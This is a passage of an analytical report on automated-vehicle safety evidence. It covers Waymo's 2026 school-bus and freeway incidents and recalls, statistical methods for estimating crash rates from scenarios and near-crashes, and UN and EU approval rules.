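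In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Most incidents could fall after the correction even if the rate had dropped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and nearly a year has passed since. Waymo reports no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

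None of these incidents would appear in a crash rate, because the cars broke the law without touching anyone.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road between stopped cars near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. The crash is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's record to June 2026, compared with 93 expected for human drivers.

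The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) cites the company's own model, in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

Phil Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late, because a careful driver would have responded to the surroundings before anyone ran out. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports his related point that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

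A rough calculation supports Koopman. Braking equally hard over the same distance removes the same amount of squared speed, in this case 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started braking at the same place from just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. The figures are rounded, and a slower car would have arrived slightly later, by which time she would have moved. But driving one or two miles per hour slower may have been enough to avoid hitting her.

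The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that does not give the car's speed inside that zone. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that the car was probably speeding moments before. This is plausible but unproven, because the car had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near the school, including whether it kept to the posted limits, according to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Neither NTSB nor NHTSA has announced a conclusion.

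### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the system had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

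Waymo's next recall lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three of its cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

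California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere. The recall covers 4,488 cars, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

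Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already corrected the software by 6 November. Hand signals were one of the situations missing from the replays of fatal crashes in Chandler.

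Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closures. Its published crash rates would not have included any, since they exclude freeways. The case files show that the problem returned after two attempts to correct it. They also show that the school-bus and freeway defects were similar, because in both a reasonable rule overrode a more important one. A car trying not to obstruct a bus drove past it, and a car avoiding another hazard could drive into a construction zone.

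### Objections to reasoning from incidents

Investigators learn of incidents partly through publicity. NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with a media report, and the clip of the Waymo car passing the patrol cars spread widely online. A human driver who did the same would rarely make the news. Strange failures also attract more attention than ordinary ones, so the incidents people remember are a poor sample of what a fleet does wrong. This is less of a problem for the Austin buses, whose cameras record both human drivers and robotaxis that pass the stop arms.

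A list of incidents also doesn't show how many times the cars faced the same situation. At two million miles a week, Waymo's 12 citations in about seven weeks amount to one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. The 12 citations would be one per 1,000 encounters if the cars met 12,000 stopped buses in that time, but one in ten if they met 120. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters but has not published it. According to Bot Mutiny, even the agency's total count of incidents is confidential.

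Hindsight makes accidents look easier to avoid than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't. The calculation for Santa Monica can lead to the same mistake, because it is easy to recommend 15 mph once everyone knows that a child ran out. It is fairer to judge a rule by whether somebody could have stated it beforehand and would accept the delay on every other trip. Slowing down near a school at drop-off time when children are about easily meets that standard, but slowing down wherever a parked car could hide a person would make traffic very slow in much of a city.

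The last objection seems the most serious for judging a whole fleet. If Waymo's benchmark is right, about 86 pedestrians avoided injury because a Waymo car was on the road instead of a human driver. Nobody can investigate crashes that never happened, so case files include the girl in Santa Monica but none of these pedestrians.

### Defects shared by a whole fleet

If a software release makes one car drive past a school bus, every car with that release is likely to do the same in the same situation, whereas one person doing so is weak evidence about other drivers. Waymo reported in its school-bus filing that all 3,067 cars had the defect. The same reasoning led to a recall in May 2026, after Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

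One case and an explanation of its mechanism are enough to prove that a defect exists, even without a denominator such as miles driven. The harm the defect will do, however, depends on how often the situation arises. When Cruise recalled its cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a small fleet might never have a second case, while a fleet driving two million miles a week would average one every 5 to 50 weeks.

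An incident proves much less if its cause is unknown. In the Austin case of January 2026, correcting the software alone might not have helped, because the assistant mistakenly answered "No" and the car then passed a bus. The other cars use the same procedure, so the same mistake could send them past a bus too, but finding out how often assistants make such mistakes requires counting their answers.

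Understanding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the correction works. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo agreed to the recall, it believed its recent changes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools. The Austin incident followed about five weeks later. Waymo's explanation of how its software misjudged the situation may well have been correct, but it did not cover every way a car could end up passing a bus.

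### Recalling a fleet with a low injury rate

Regulators took these steps against a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The recalls are consistent with that record, because a recall concerns a defect, and a car model with an excellent crash record still needs one if its seat belts fail. A recall can also be cheap for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo owns all the cars and had corrected the school-bus software before it filed the recall. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. Fixing the defect makes the fleet safer, so a lower average crash rate than human drivers is no reason to leave it uncorrected.

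The freeway ban needs a stronger justification because it takes away a service. Waymo's low injury rate comes from surface streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways, where a car travelling at high speed in a closed lane may encounter workers on foot. The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is also weak evidence of safety because, even if the incidents were independent of one another, it would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident, at 95% confidence. Waymo had also already returned to freeways twice after changes meant to solve the problem.

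The best argument against the ban is that passengers will still travel on freeways, mostly with human drivers, who also crash and hit road workers. If Waymo's safety advantage on freeways were as large as on city streets, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevented. Waymo has not driven enough freeway miles to show that it is, so the department had to decide without knowing. It stopped the freeway service, where the evidence of safety was thin and the same failure kept recurring, and let the service continue on city streets, where the evidence is strong. That seems reasonable, at least until Waymo has a fix it can test in closed lanes with no workers in them.

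## Can scores from single scenarios be turned into a crash rate?

Researchers can estimate a crash rate from scored scenes or simulated scenarios, but the estimates are rough and have not yet replaced road mileage. With a reliable conversion, California's regulators could have used Waymo's near misses on freeways to estimate how many crashes to expect.

### Extrapolating from the most critical scenes

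Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often events more extreme than any on record will happen, such as the sea rising above a dike. The analyst fits a curve to the highest water levels so far and extends it to the top of the dike. In traffic, the scores of a criticality metric replace the water levels, and a collision replaces the flood. The analyst fits the curve only to the scores of the most dangerous scenes, because the more numerous harmless ones would otherwise determine its shape and make it misleading.

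The analyst therefore chooses a threshold *u* and keeps only the scores above it. If the threshold is high enough, these scores approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that such a score *I* exceeds the threshold by more than *z* is

*P*(*I* > *u* + *z* | *I* > *u*) = (1 + *ξz*/*b*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale *b* describes how far the scores spread above the threshold, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly scores become rarer as they get higher. If *ξ* is negative, the scores have an upper limit. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*z*/*b*). To estimate the crash rate, the analyst sets *u* + *z* to the score that means a collision, then multiplies the resulting probability by the number of scores above the threshold per kilometre.

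Songchitruksa and Tarko first suggested this for traffic in 2006, according to Junietz. They measured post-encroachment times for vehicles turning right at intersections and estimated the number of collisions from them. At most intersections, the average number of collisions over four years lay within the 95% interval of the estimate. At the others, it was sometimes above the interval and sometimes below. They suspected that the same post-encroachment time can represent different levels of danger at different places.

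Junietz applied extreme value theory to the German motorway recordings that he had scored with his Trajectory Criticality Index, on which 100% means an unavoidable crash. The recordings cover about 45,000 km and contain no crash. By the rule of three, that distance alone shows only that crashes are at least 15,000 km apart on average. Extreme value theory raised this lower bound to between 100,000 and 1 million km, depending on the threshold. This is roughly a tenfold gain, but the bound is still far below the 8 million km that German motorway drivers average between crashes.

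The best estimates were much less stable than the lower bound. In Junietz's main calculation, the threshold was 12.5%, the scale was 5.5 and the shape was close to zero, with an uncertainty of ±0.35. The table shows the formula's results for four shapes within that range.

| Shape *ξ* | Chance that a scene above the threshold is a crash |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 14,000 |
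| 0.2 | 1 in 1,300 |

The same data therefore fit both a fleet that never crashes and one that crashes thousands of times as often as the curve with *ξ* = 0 suggests. A higher threshold reduces the influence of harmless scenes but leaves less data. At a threshold of 23%, Junietz would have had only 11 scenes left.

Changing the metric's settings also changed the results. When Junietz searched for escape manoeuvres from fewer starting points, the highest score rose from 38% to 78%, yet the best estimate of the distance between crashes was about 10 billion km. This estimate implied safer driving even though the scenes scored as more dangerous, because the new scores happened to fit a curve that fell off more steeply. With another formula for reaction time, even the lower bound rose above 10 million km. Junietz concludes that the lower bound stays between 100,000 and 1 million km whatever the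 settings, but this was true only of his changes to the threshold, not of his change to how the metric treats reaction time.

Junietz claims only that the data did not refute his metric. The test was lenient, because the drone filmed straight stretches in good weather and the true crash rate under those conditions is unknown. He would have accepted any lower bound between 15,000 km and 100 million km. The index also doesn't measure how severe a crash would be, so even a perfect extrapolation would give the rate of all crashes, not of fatal ones.

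### Predictions that failed

Jonasson and Rootzén used data from an American study that recorded 100 cars in everyday driving. They scored each near-crash in which the car almost hit the vehicle ahead by its shortest time-to-collision. From these scores, they estimated that such a near-crash had a 2 in 100,000 chance of becoming a crash. The same data contained 384 such near-crashes and 14 crashes, or about one crash for every 27 near-crashes, so the estimate was far too low. Junietz writes that the true probability was 175 times the estimate, but the figures he quotes imply a factor of about 1,800.

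Jonasson and Rootzén explained that the crashes happened in slow-moving traffic and the near-crashes in free-flowing traffic. Time-to-collision was a poor measure for comparing the two, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a slow and a fast approach.

Åsljung and colleagues compared time-to-collision with the brake threat number, which measures how much of the available braking a driver needs. The crash rate they extrapolated from the brake threat number was consistent with accident statistics, but they predicted no collisions from time-to-collision. They concluded that a metric should measure how close a car is to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, rather than to the collision itself.

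In a third study, Gordon and colleagues estimated how often cars leave their lane and got about seven times the actual rate of lane-departure crashes. Part of the gap arises because many drivers who leave their lane steer back without crashing. Extrapolating to a crash rate therefore requires a score that corresponds to a crash, which reaching the edge of a lane does not.

Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos write in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* that no statistical analysis of criticality metrics can quantify the risk that remains when a system goes on the road. This claim is too strong for human drivers, for whom the brake threat number gave a plausible crash rate. It is more convincing for a new automated system, because it is not yet possible to check whether an estimated crash rate is plausible.

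### Adding up the risk of each scenario

A crash rate can also be built up from types of scenario. If a car meets scenario type *i* with frequency *fᵢ* and has a probability *pᵢ* of crashing each time, its crash rate is

*λ* = Σ *fᵢpᵢ*.

The frequencies come from recorded traffic and the probabilities from simulations or track tests. To estimate harm instead of crashes, the analyst multiplies each term by the expected severity. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the result as the risk over all scenarios in the operational design domain.

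An invented example with three types of scenario shows where the difficulty lies.

| Scenario | Encounters per million km | Chance of a crash each time | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 200,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.1 |
| Another car cuts in | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| An unlit object lies in the lane at night | 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

If the frequency of cut-ins is wrong by 10%, the total changes by 0.02 crashes per million km. If unlit objects are three times as common as assumed, the total more than doubles, to 1.8. The rarest scenario contributes most of the risk, and its frequency is also the hardest to measure. If an analyst found two such objects in a million kilometres of recordings, the 95% confidence interval for their true frequency would run from 0.24 to 7.2 per million km. The total could then be anywhere from 0.36 to 2.1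 crashes per million km. If human drivers had one crash per million km, the system's crash rate could be anywhere from about a third of theirs to about twice theirs.

To measure the frequency of these objects to within about 20%, the analyst would need to record around 100 of them, which would take 50 million km of driving. The method still needs mileage, but the mileage is easier to collect because human-driven cars with cameras can record how often objects lie in the road, and the count remains valid when the developer updates the software.

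That advantage is smaller for scenarios that the automated car influences. A car that leaves a long gap ahead may experience more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did. Betschinske and colleagues note this dependence on the car's own driving as a weakness of calculations that multiply probabilities from different sources.

The crash rate also depends on the details within each type of scenario. Op den Camp and colleagues compare 2,195 cut-ins from about 35,000 km of driving in the Netherlands with 161 from 2,500 km in Germany. Cut-ins were about equally frequent in both countries, at just over six per 100 km, but the most common time headway at the start of the lane change was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany. The German sample is too small for firm conclusions, but if the difference is real, a system could have a higher crash risk per cut-in on Dutch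 roads. Drivers who cut in at short distances also tended to have a smaller speed difference. Simulations that choose gap and speed independently would therefore include too many cut-ins with both a short gap and a large speed difference.

### A worked case with real data

de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, carried out the whole calculation for adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They chose a simple system with a human driver as backup to demonstrate the method. Twenty drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, which gave 63 hours of recordings. The team counted three types of scenario, simulated each many times, and estimated the probability of at least a moderate injury from the speed of impact.

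| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Average time between injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 175,000 hours |
| Another car cuts in | 4.71 | 57,000 hours |
| The car catches up with a slower one | 4.62 | 1.3 billion hours |

Adding the three rates gives one injury in about 43,000 hours. This sum is an upper bound on the injury rate for these scenarios, because it counts events that belong to more than one type more than once. Cut-ins make up 16% of the encounters but 75% of the estimated risk.

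These results depend heavily on the simulated driver, who takes over after a warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds. Without that driver, the injury risk when the car ahead brakes is 40 times as high. Cut-ins, where the driver can hardly help, would then contribute the least risk of the three scenarios instead of the most. A robotaxi has no such driver, so the ranking of scenarios for a driver-assistance system is a poor guide to which scenarios matter most for a robotaxi.

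The team also repeated the simulations with weaker braking, as on a slippery road. The risk of injury when the car ahead braked was then about fifty times as high. If 2% of such encounters happened on slippery roads, they would cause about as many injuries as the other 98%. The actual percentage can't be determined from the recordings, because the team made them in daylight and good weather.

Even the common scenarios did not occur at a constant rate. The counts per hour varied more than they would under a Poisson distribution, probably because cut-ins depend on the road, the driver and the time of day. A confidence interval that assumes a constant rate would therefore be too narrow. De Gelder and colleagues mention a list of 67 scenario types as a starting point for a full assessment and expect a complex domain to need more. Any type missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, so the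 result is an upper bound on total risk only if the list is complete.

Regulators could use the same figures to set a limit for each scenario. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate of harmful events for any one type of scenario, together with an estimate of how often that type occurs. If the limit is 0.1 crashes per million km, then with the frequencies in the invented example, the system would be allowed to crash in at most one of 200,000 cut-ins, but in one of 20 encounters with an unlit object. This pass mark has a clear meaning, which a plain pass rate lacks. But a limit for each type doesn't restrict the total, so a system that just met this limit in 67 types of scenario could have 6.7 crashes per million km.

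### Making dangerous situations more common

The probability of a crash in each scenario is also hard to estimate when it is very small. Suppose a system crashes in one in 100,000 cut-ins. If testers simulate cut-ins as they occur in traffic, they need about 10 million runs to get 100 crashes, and nearly all the computing time goes into harmless cases.

Importance sampling reduces this effort. The testers choose dangerous cases more often than they occur, then give each one less weight. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in real traffic and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimated crash probability is

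*p* = (1/*N*) Σ *R*(*xⱼ*) *f*(*xⱼ*)/*g*(*xⱼ*),

where *N* is the number of runs and *R* is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a very short gap and the system crashes in a tenth of these. The testers make half of all simulated cut-ins this short, 5,000 times the natural share, so they give each short cut-in a weight of 1/5,000. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 cut-ins are short and about 100 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 100/5,000/2,000, or one in 100,000 cut-ins, which matches the true rate. With short cut-ins at their natural share, the testers would need 10 million runs for about the same precision.

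The speed-up depends on knowing which cut-ins are dangerous. Suppose the system also crashes in one of 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, for example because low sun blinds a camera. The true crash probability is then twice as high. With only about 1,000 ordinary cut-ins in the test, the testers will almost certainly miss this fault and report half the true value, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If they do catch one such crash, it has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 50 times the true value. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but testers normally run the test only once.

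de Gelder and colleagues let the simulation find the dangerous region. They first ran 10,000 cases at their natural frequencies, took the 200 with the lowest time-to-collision, and concentrated the next round on similar cases. This is practical, but the choice of a criticality metric then influences where the testers look. The results also remained uncertain. For braking by the car ahead, the standard deviation of the estimated injury probability was almost half the estimate. For catching up with a slower car, it was about as large as the estimate itself.

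Ding Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to lane changes, where a single manoeuvre creates the danger. A longer drive is harder because other road users make decisions at every moment, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all these decisions. If testers changed the probability of each of 100 successive decisions by only 10%, the combined weight could differ from 1 by a factor of nearly 14,000, and a few runs with large weights would dominate the estimate. It is therefore better to change only the few decisions that matter. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues did this with dense reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that focuses training on safety-critical moments. The crash rate given earlier for Autoware.Universe comes from a similar simulation.

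Testers could do something similar on real roads by choosing difficult routes. Betschinske and colleagues found proposals for this, but no study that calculated how much test mileage it saves. Correcting for the choice of routes requires knowing how often every relevant combination of road, weather and traffic naturally occurs, which is much harder to obtain than the distribution of gaps in a cut-in.

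### Ranking cars without scenario frequencies

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) leave out frequency data in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* because good data are expensive. They define a range of possible scenarios, treat each as equally likely, and calculate the share that becomes dangerous, which is the volume of the dangerous region divided by the volume of the whole range. Rare scenarios then need no special treatment because testers choose them as often as any others.

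The team modelled the adaptive cruise control of six production cars from road-test data and simulated how each would follow another car for five seconds. The cars differed clearly in their share of dangerous scenarios, as judged by time-to-collision. The car ranked safest aimed for a gap of less than half a second to the car ahead, by far the shortest of the six, so a ranking by time headway might well have put it last. It did well on time-to-collision because its controller responds strongly to differences in speed, on which that metric also depends.

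Zhou and colleagues point out that the share of dangerous scenarios is not a crash rate. It also depends on choices unrelated to the car. For one simple controller, the share rose from 3.6% to 17.2% when they extended the simulated scenario from 0.2 to 5 seconds. The method is therefore only suitable for comparing cars over the same range of scenarios.

The volume method can even rank cars in the wrong order. Suppose one car fails in 2% of the scenarios, all of them extremely rare in traffic, and another fails in a different 1% that drivers meet every day. The method rates the second car safer, although it would crash far more often. Zhou and colleagues argue that this matters little for highly automated cars, because two good systems differ only in a few rare cases with similar probabilities. But one rare failure may occur a thousand times as often as another. Their experiment did not test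 the argument, because the six cars had driver assistance, not high automation. The method seems useful for comparing designs early, when frequency data are lacking, but not for deciding whether a fleet is safe enough.

### Do near-crashes and crashes have the same causes?

Any estimate of crash rates from near-crashes assumes that a crash is a near-crash that went slightly worse. Christer Hydén, a Swedish traffic researcher, arranged traffic events in a pyramid, with ordinary encounters at the base, conflicts of increasing severity above them and crashes at the top. If the ratios between these levels stay constant, an analyst can infer the number of crashes by counting the more frequent conflicts.

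There is some evidence from human driving that near-crashes and hard braking are related to crashes. Guo and colleagues examined the 100-car study and found that the causes of crashes also appeared in near-crashes. Crash and near-crash frequencies were correlated for all six factors they analysed, including distraction, weather and lighting. Stipancic and colleagues counted hard braking using smartphone data and found that places with more hard braking tended to have more crashes, especially at intersections. The rank correlation was 0.5 to 0.6, which is good enough to decide which intersection to inspect first, but not to predict how many crashes it will have. They could not establish a link between hard braking and crash severity.

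But the pyramid's ratio of near-crashes to crashes differs by type of crash. In the data from Guo and colleagues, conflicts with the vehicle ahead led to 380 near-crashes and 15 crashes, a ratio of 25 to 1. Conflicts involving a single vehicle led to 48 near-crashes and 24 crashes, a ratio of 2 to 1. Suppose an automated fleet driving the same distance had 200 fewer near-crashes with vehicles ahead and 50 more involving a single vehicle. It would have 35% fewer near-crashes in total, but at these ratios it would have about 56 crashes instead of 39. Analysts should therefore convert each type separately, with its own ratio.

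Even those ratios may be wrong for an automated fleet, because they reflect how often people manage to brake or swerve at the last moment. An automated car may respond early to nearly every hazard it detects, so that few near-crashes occur. Junietz gives the example of an object that the sensors can't detect, which the car hits at full speed whenever it lies in the car's path. There are then no near-crashes of this kind to extrapolate from.

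Suppose we estimate from a fleet's near-crashes that it will crash once per 100 million km, but every 5 million km it also meets an object in its path that its cars can't detect. The fleet will then have 21 crashes per 100 million km. Collecting more near-crashes would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. If a car passes 20 centimetres from an object it can't detect, the log might not record a near-crash, because the object doesn't appear in it.

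Human drivers also hit things they never saw, so Junietz is too generous in thinking that they avoid this problem by applying their experience to new situations. But different drivers fail in different ways and at different times, while every car in a fleet may fail to detect the same object. The Uber crash in Tempe was close to such a failure, because the car hardly slowed before the impact.

Developers can partly close this gap by looking for earlier signs of failure than a near-crash. They could record how late the system detected each object and examine the longest delays, even if the car then stopped comfortably. An independent sensor, such as a roadside camera, could reveal objects that the car missed. An operator with many years of crash records could check whether near-crashes in one year predict crashes in the next. If near-crashes predicted each type of crash, the case for using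 them with that fleet would be much stronger.

### Shortening the road test

Developers may not need to fully convert scenario scores into a crash rate if they can shorten the road test. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to do this, using an automatic emergency braking system as their main example. Some are purely statistical, and others replace part of the driving with simulation or scenario tests. They found that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can replace road testing.

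One of the better-developed methods is to count a more frequent event that comes before the harm. If one unnecessary braking in 50 led to a rear-end collision, a developer could allow 50 times as many unnecessary brakings as collisions, and the test would need only a fiftieth of the distance. The developer could also go back another step and count false predictions of a collision, most of which never trigger the brakes. However, if the developer establishes each of two probabilities with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the combined result is only 90%.

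Knowledge of the system's design can reduce the driving needed even further. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) about a system that fails to react, such knowledge reduces the data required by a factor of 100. This reduction depends on the example's assumptions, and the example leaves out other uncertainties.

Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and misses an object only if both sensors miss it. To show directly that the car misses fewer than one object in a million, the developer would need to test it on 3 million objects without a miss, by the rule of three. If the sensors fail independently, the developer only needs to show that each misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 objects. But if heavy spray hides one object in 10,000 from both sensors at once, the car misses objects about 100 times as often as the developer calculated.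 Separate tests of the sensors would probably not reveal this.

Data from an earlier version of the system can also shorten the test if the developer uses them as prior knowledge in a Bayesian calculation. But Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably, and that no standard method exists for deciding how much weight to give the old data. Until there is one, they recommend starting without prior knowledge, which means driving the full distance.

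Betschinske and colleagues rate extreme value theory as very promising, since in similar applications it has needed much less driving than simply counting events. It still lacks rules for choosing the metric. For scenario tests, there is no direct way to state how many kilometres of driving a given set of scenarios replaces. They expect some road testing to remain necessary even if this problem is solved, because developers need data from real traffic to check that their scenarios cover it.

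## How do safety frameworks and regulators combine the two kinds of evidence?

Most regulators ask for the two kinds of evidence at different times, and they rarely try to convert scenario results into a crash rate. Before approval, a manufacturer has too little mileage to establish a crash rate, so the authority examines scenario tests and the company's procedures. Once the cars are in service, crash and incident data show whether they are as safe as the tests suggested. The United States has no federal review of this kind before cars enter service.

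### The UN's multi-pillar method

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that sets technical rules for vehicles, has built its approach on several "pillars" of evidence. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, from a standards organisation for vehicle testing, lists six elements. For the earlier cut-in, they might work like this:

| Element | Use for cut-ins | Stage |
|---|---|---|
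| Scenario catalogue | Lists cut-ins, with ranges for gaps and speeds | Before approval |
| Simulation | Runs thousands of combinations | Before approval |
| Track test | Repeats a few of them with a real car and a soft target | Before approval |
| Road test | Shows how the car handles cut-ins that other drivers happen to make | Before approval |
| Audit | Examines how the manufacturer chose the cases and checked its simulator | Mainly before approval |
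| In-service monitoring | Counts real cut-ins and the crashes that follow | After approval |

Only in-service monitoring can produce a precise crash rate. By the rule of three, a road test of 100,000 km without a crash would exclude only rates above one crash per 33,000 km. The purpose of a road test is to reveal problems missing from the scenario catalogue.

DGITM (2025), a directorate of the French transport ministry, says that monitoring results should also lead to new scenarios. It describes a plan for about ten "essential" scenarios that every system would have to face, whatever its use. A short common list makes systems easier to compare, but developers can also prepare for those specific scenarios.

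### The UN regulation and its status

On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted identical rules for automated driving under two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country must decide whether to put the regulation into national law. Twelve parties voted for it and three abstained (Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia), according to the forum's minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

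Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), this would take about a month, but the treaty procedure is slower. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 members do, which means at least 13 objections. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the members took part in the vote and all of those agreed, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In the same article, a UN official expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

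The rules cover systems from Level 3 upwards. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and controlling risks over the driving system's whole life. It must also show that its test tools are credible, equip the cars to record safety data, and report significant safety events after launch. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety argument and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

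The legal standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This could mean having a lower crash rate than careful drivers, or driving as a careful person would in each situation. Draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers use a reference driver model, data on how people behave, or both. The standard can therefore involve both kinds of evidence, but two manufacturers could meet it in ways that are hard to compare.

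In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, according to a paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs. These requirements could easily become a formality because no authority has to check them.

Another open question is what manufacturers should monitor. The European Commission has presented research on "lagging" indicators, such as crashes, and "leading" ones, such as near misses. The researchers used recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time-to-collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash ranks as more dangerous on this metric than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

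An indicator with that score ranks risk well but would raise too many false alarms. For example, a threshold consistent with the score could catch 80% of crashes and also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the authority would get about 25,000 false alarms for each crash it caught. Leading indicators therefore seem better for following trends in a fleet than for judging single events.

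### The European Union

The EU already has a binding rule for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Manufacturers need approval before they can sell these vehicles, and member states keep the right to regulate where the vehicles may drive.

The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an *overall* level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is a criterion for average risk, close to the positive risk balance described earlier. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative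 value. To show this from deaths alone, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,500 vehicles driving 12 hours a day about four and a half years.

No manufacturer can do this before approval, so approval depends largely on how the system behaves in single situations. The system must obey traffic rules, respond to road works and police officers, and anticipate danger from pedestrians hidden from view. It must handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain, and it may not prioritize its passengers' lives over those of people outside the vehicle. On paper, low average risk does not excuse a breach of these duties, so a system like Waymo's, which drove past school buses and into closed lanes, could meet the overall risk criterion and still breach them.

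The regulation is in force, with amendments from March 2026. Before the amendments, the EU's approval scheme limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, according to draft recitals published by Europalov. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendments lifted this limit only for automated parking. For robotaxis, the limit works a little like a risk-limited introduction, since it restricts the total harm while there is little evidence. But a good safety record does not automatically raise the limit.

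### The United Kingdom

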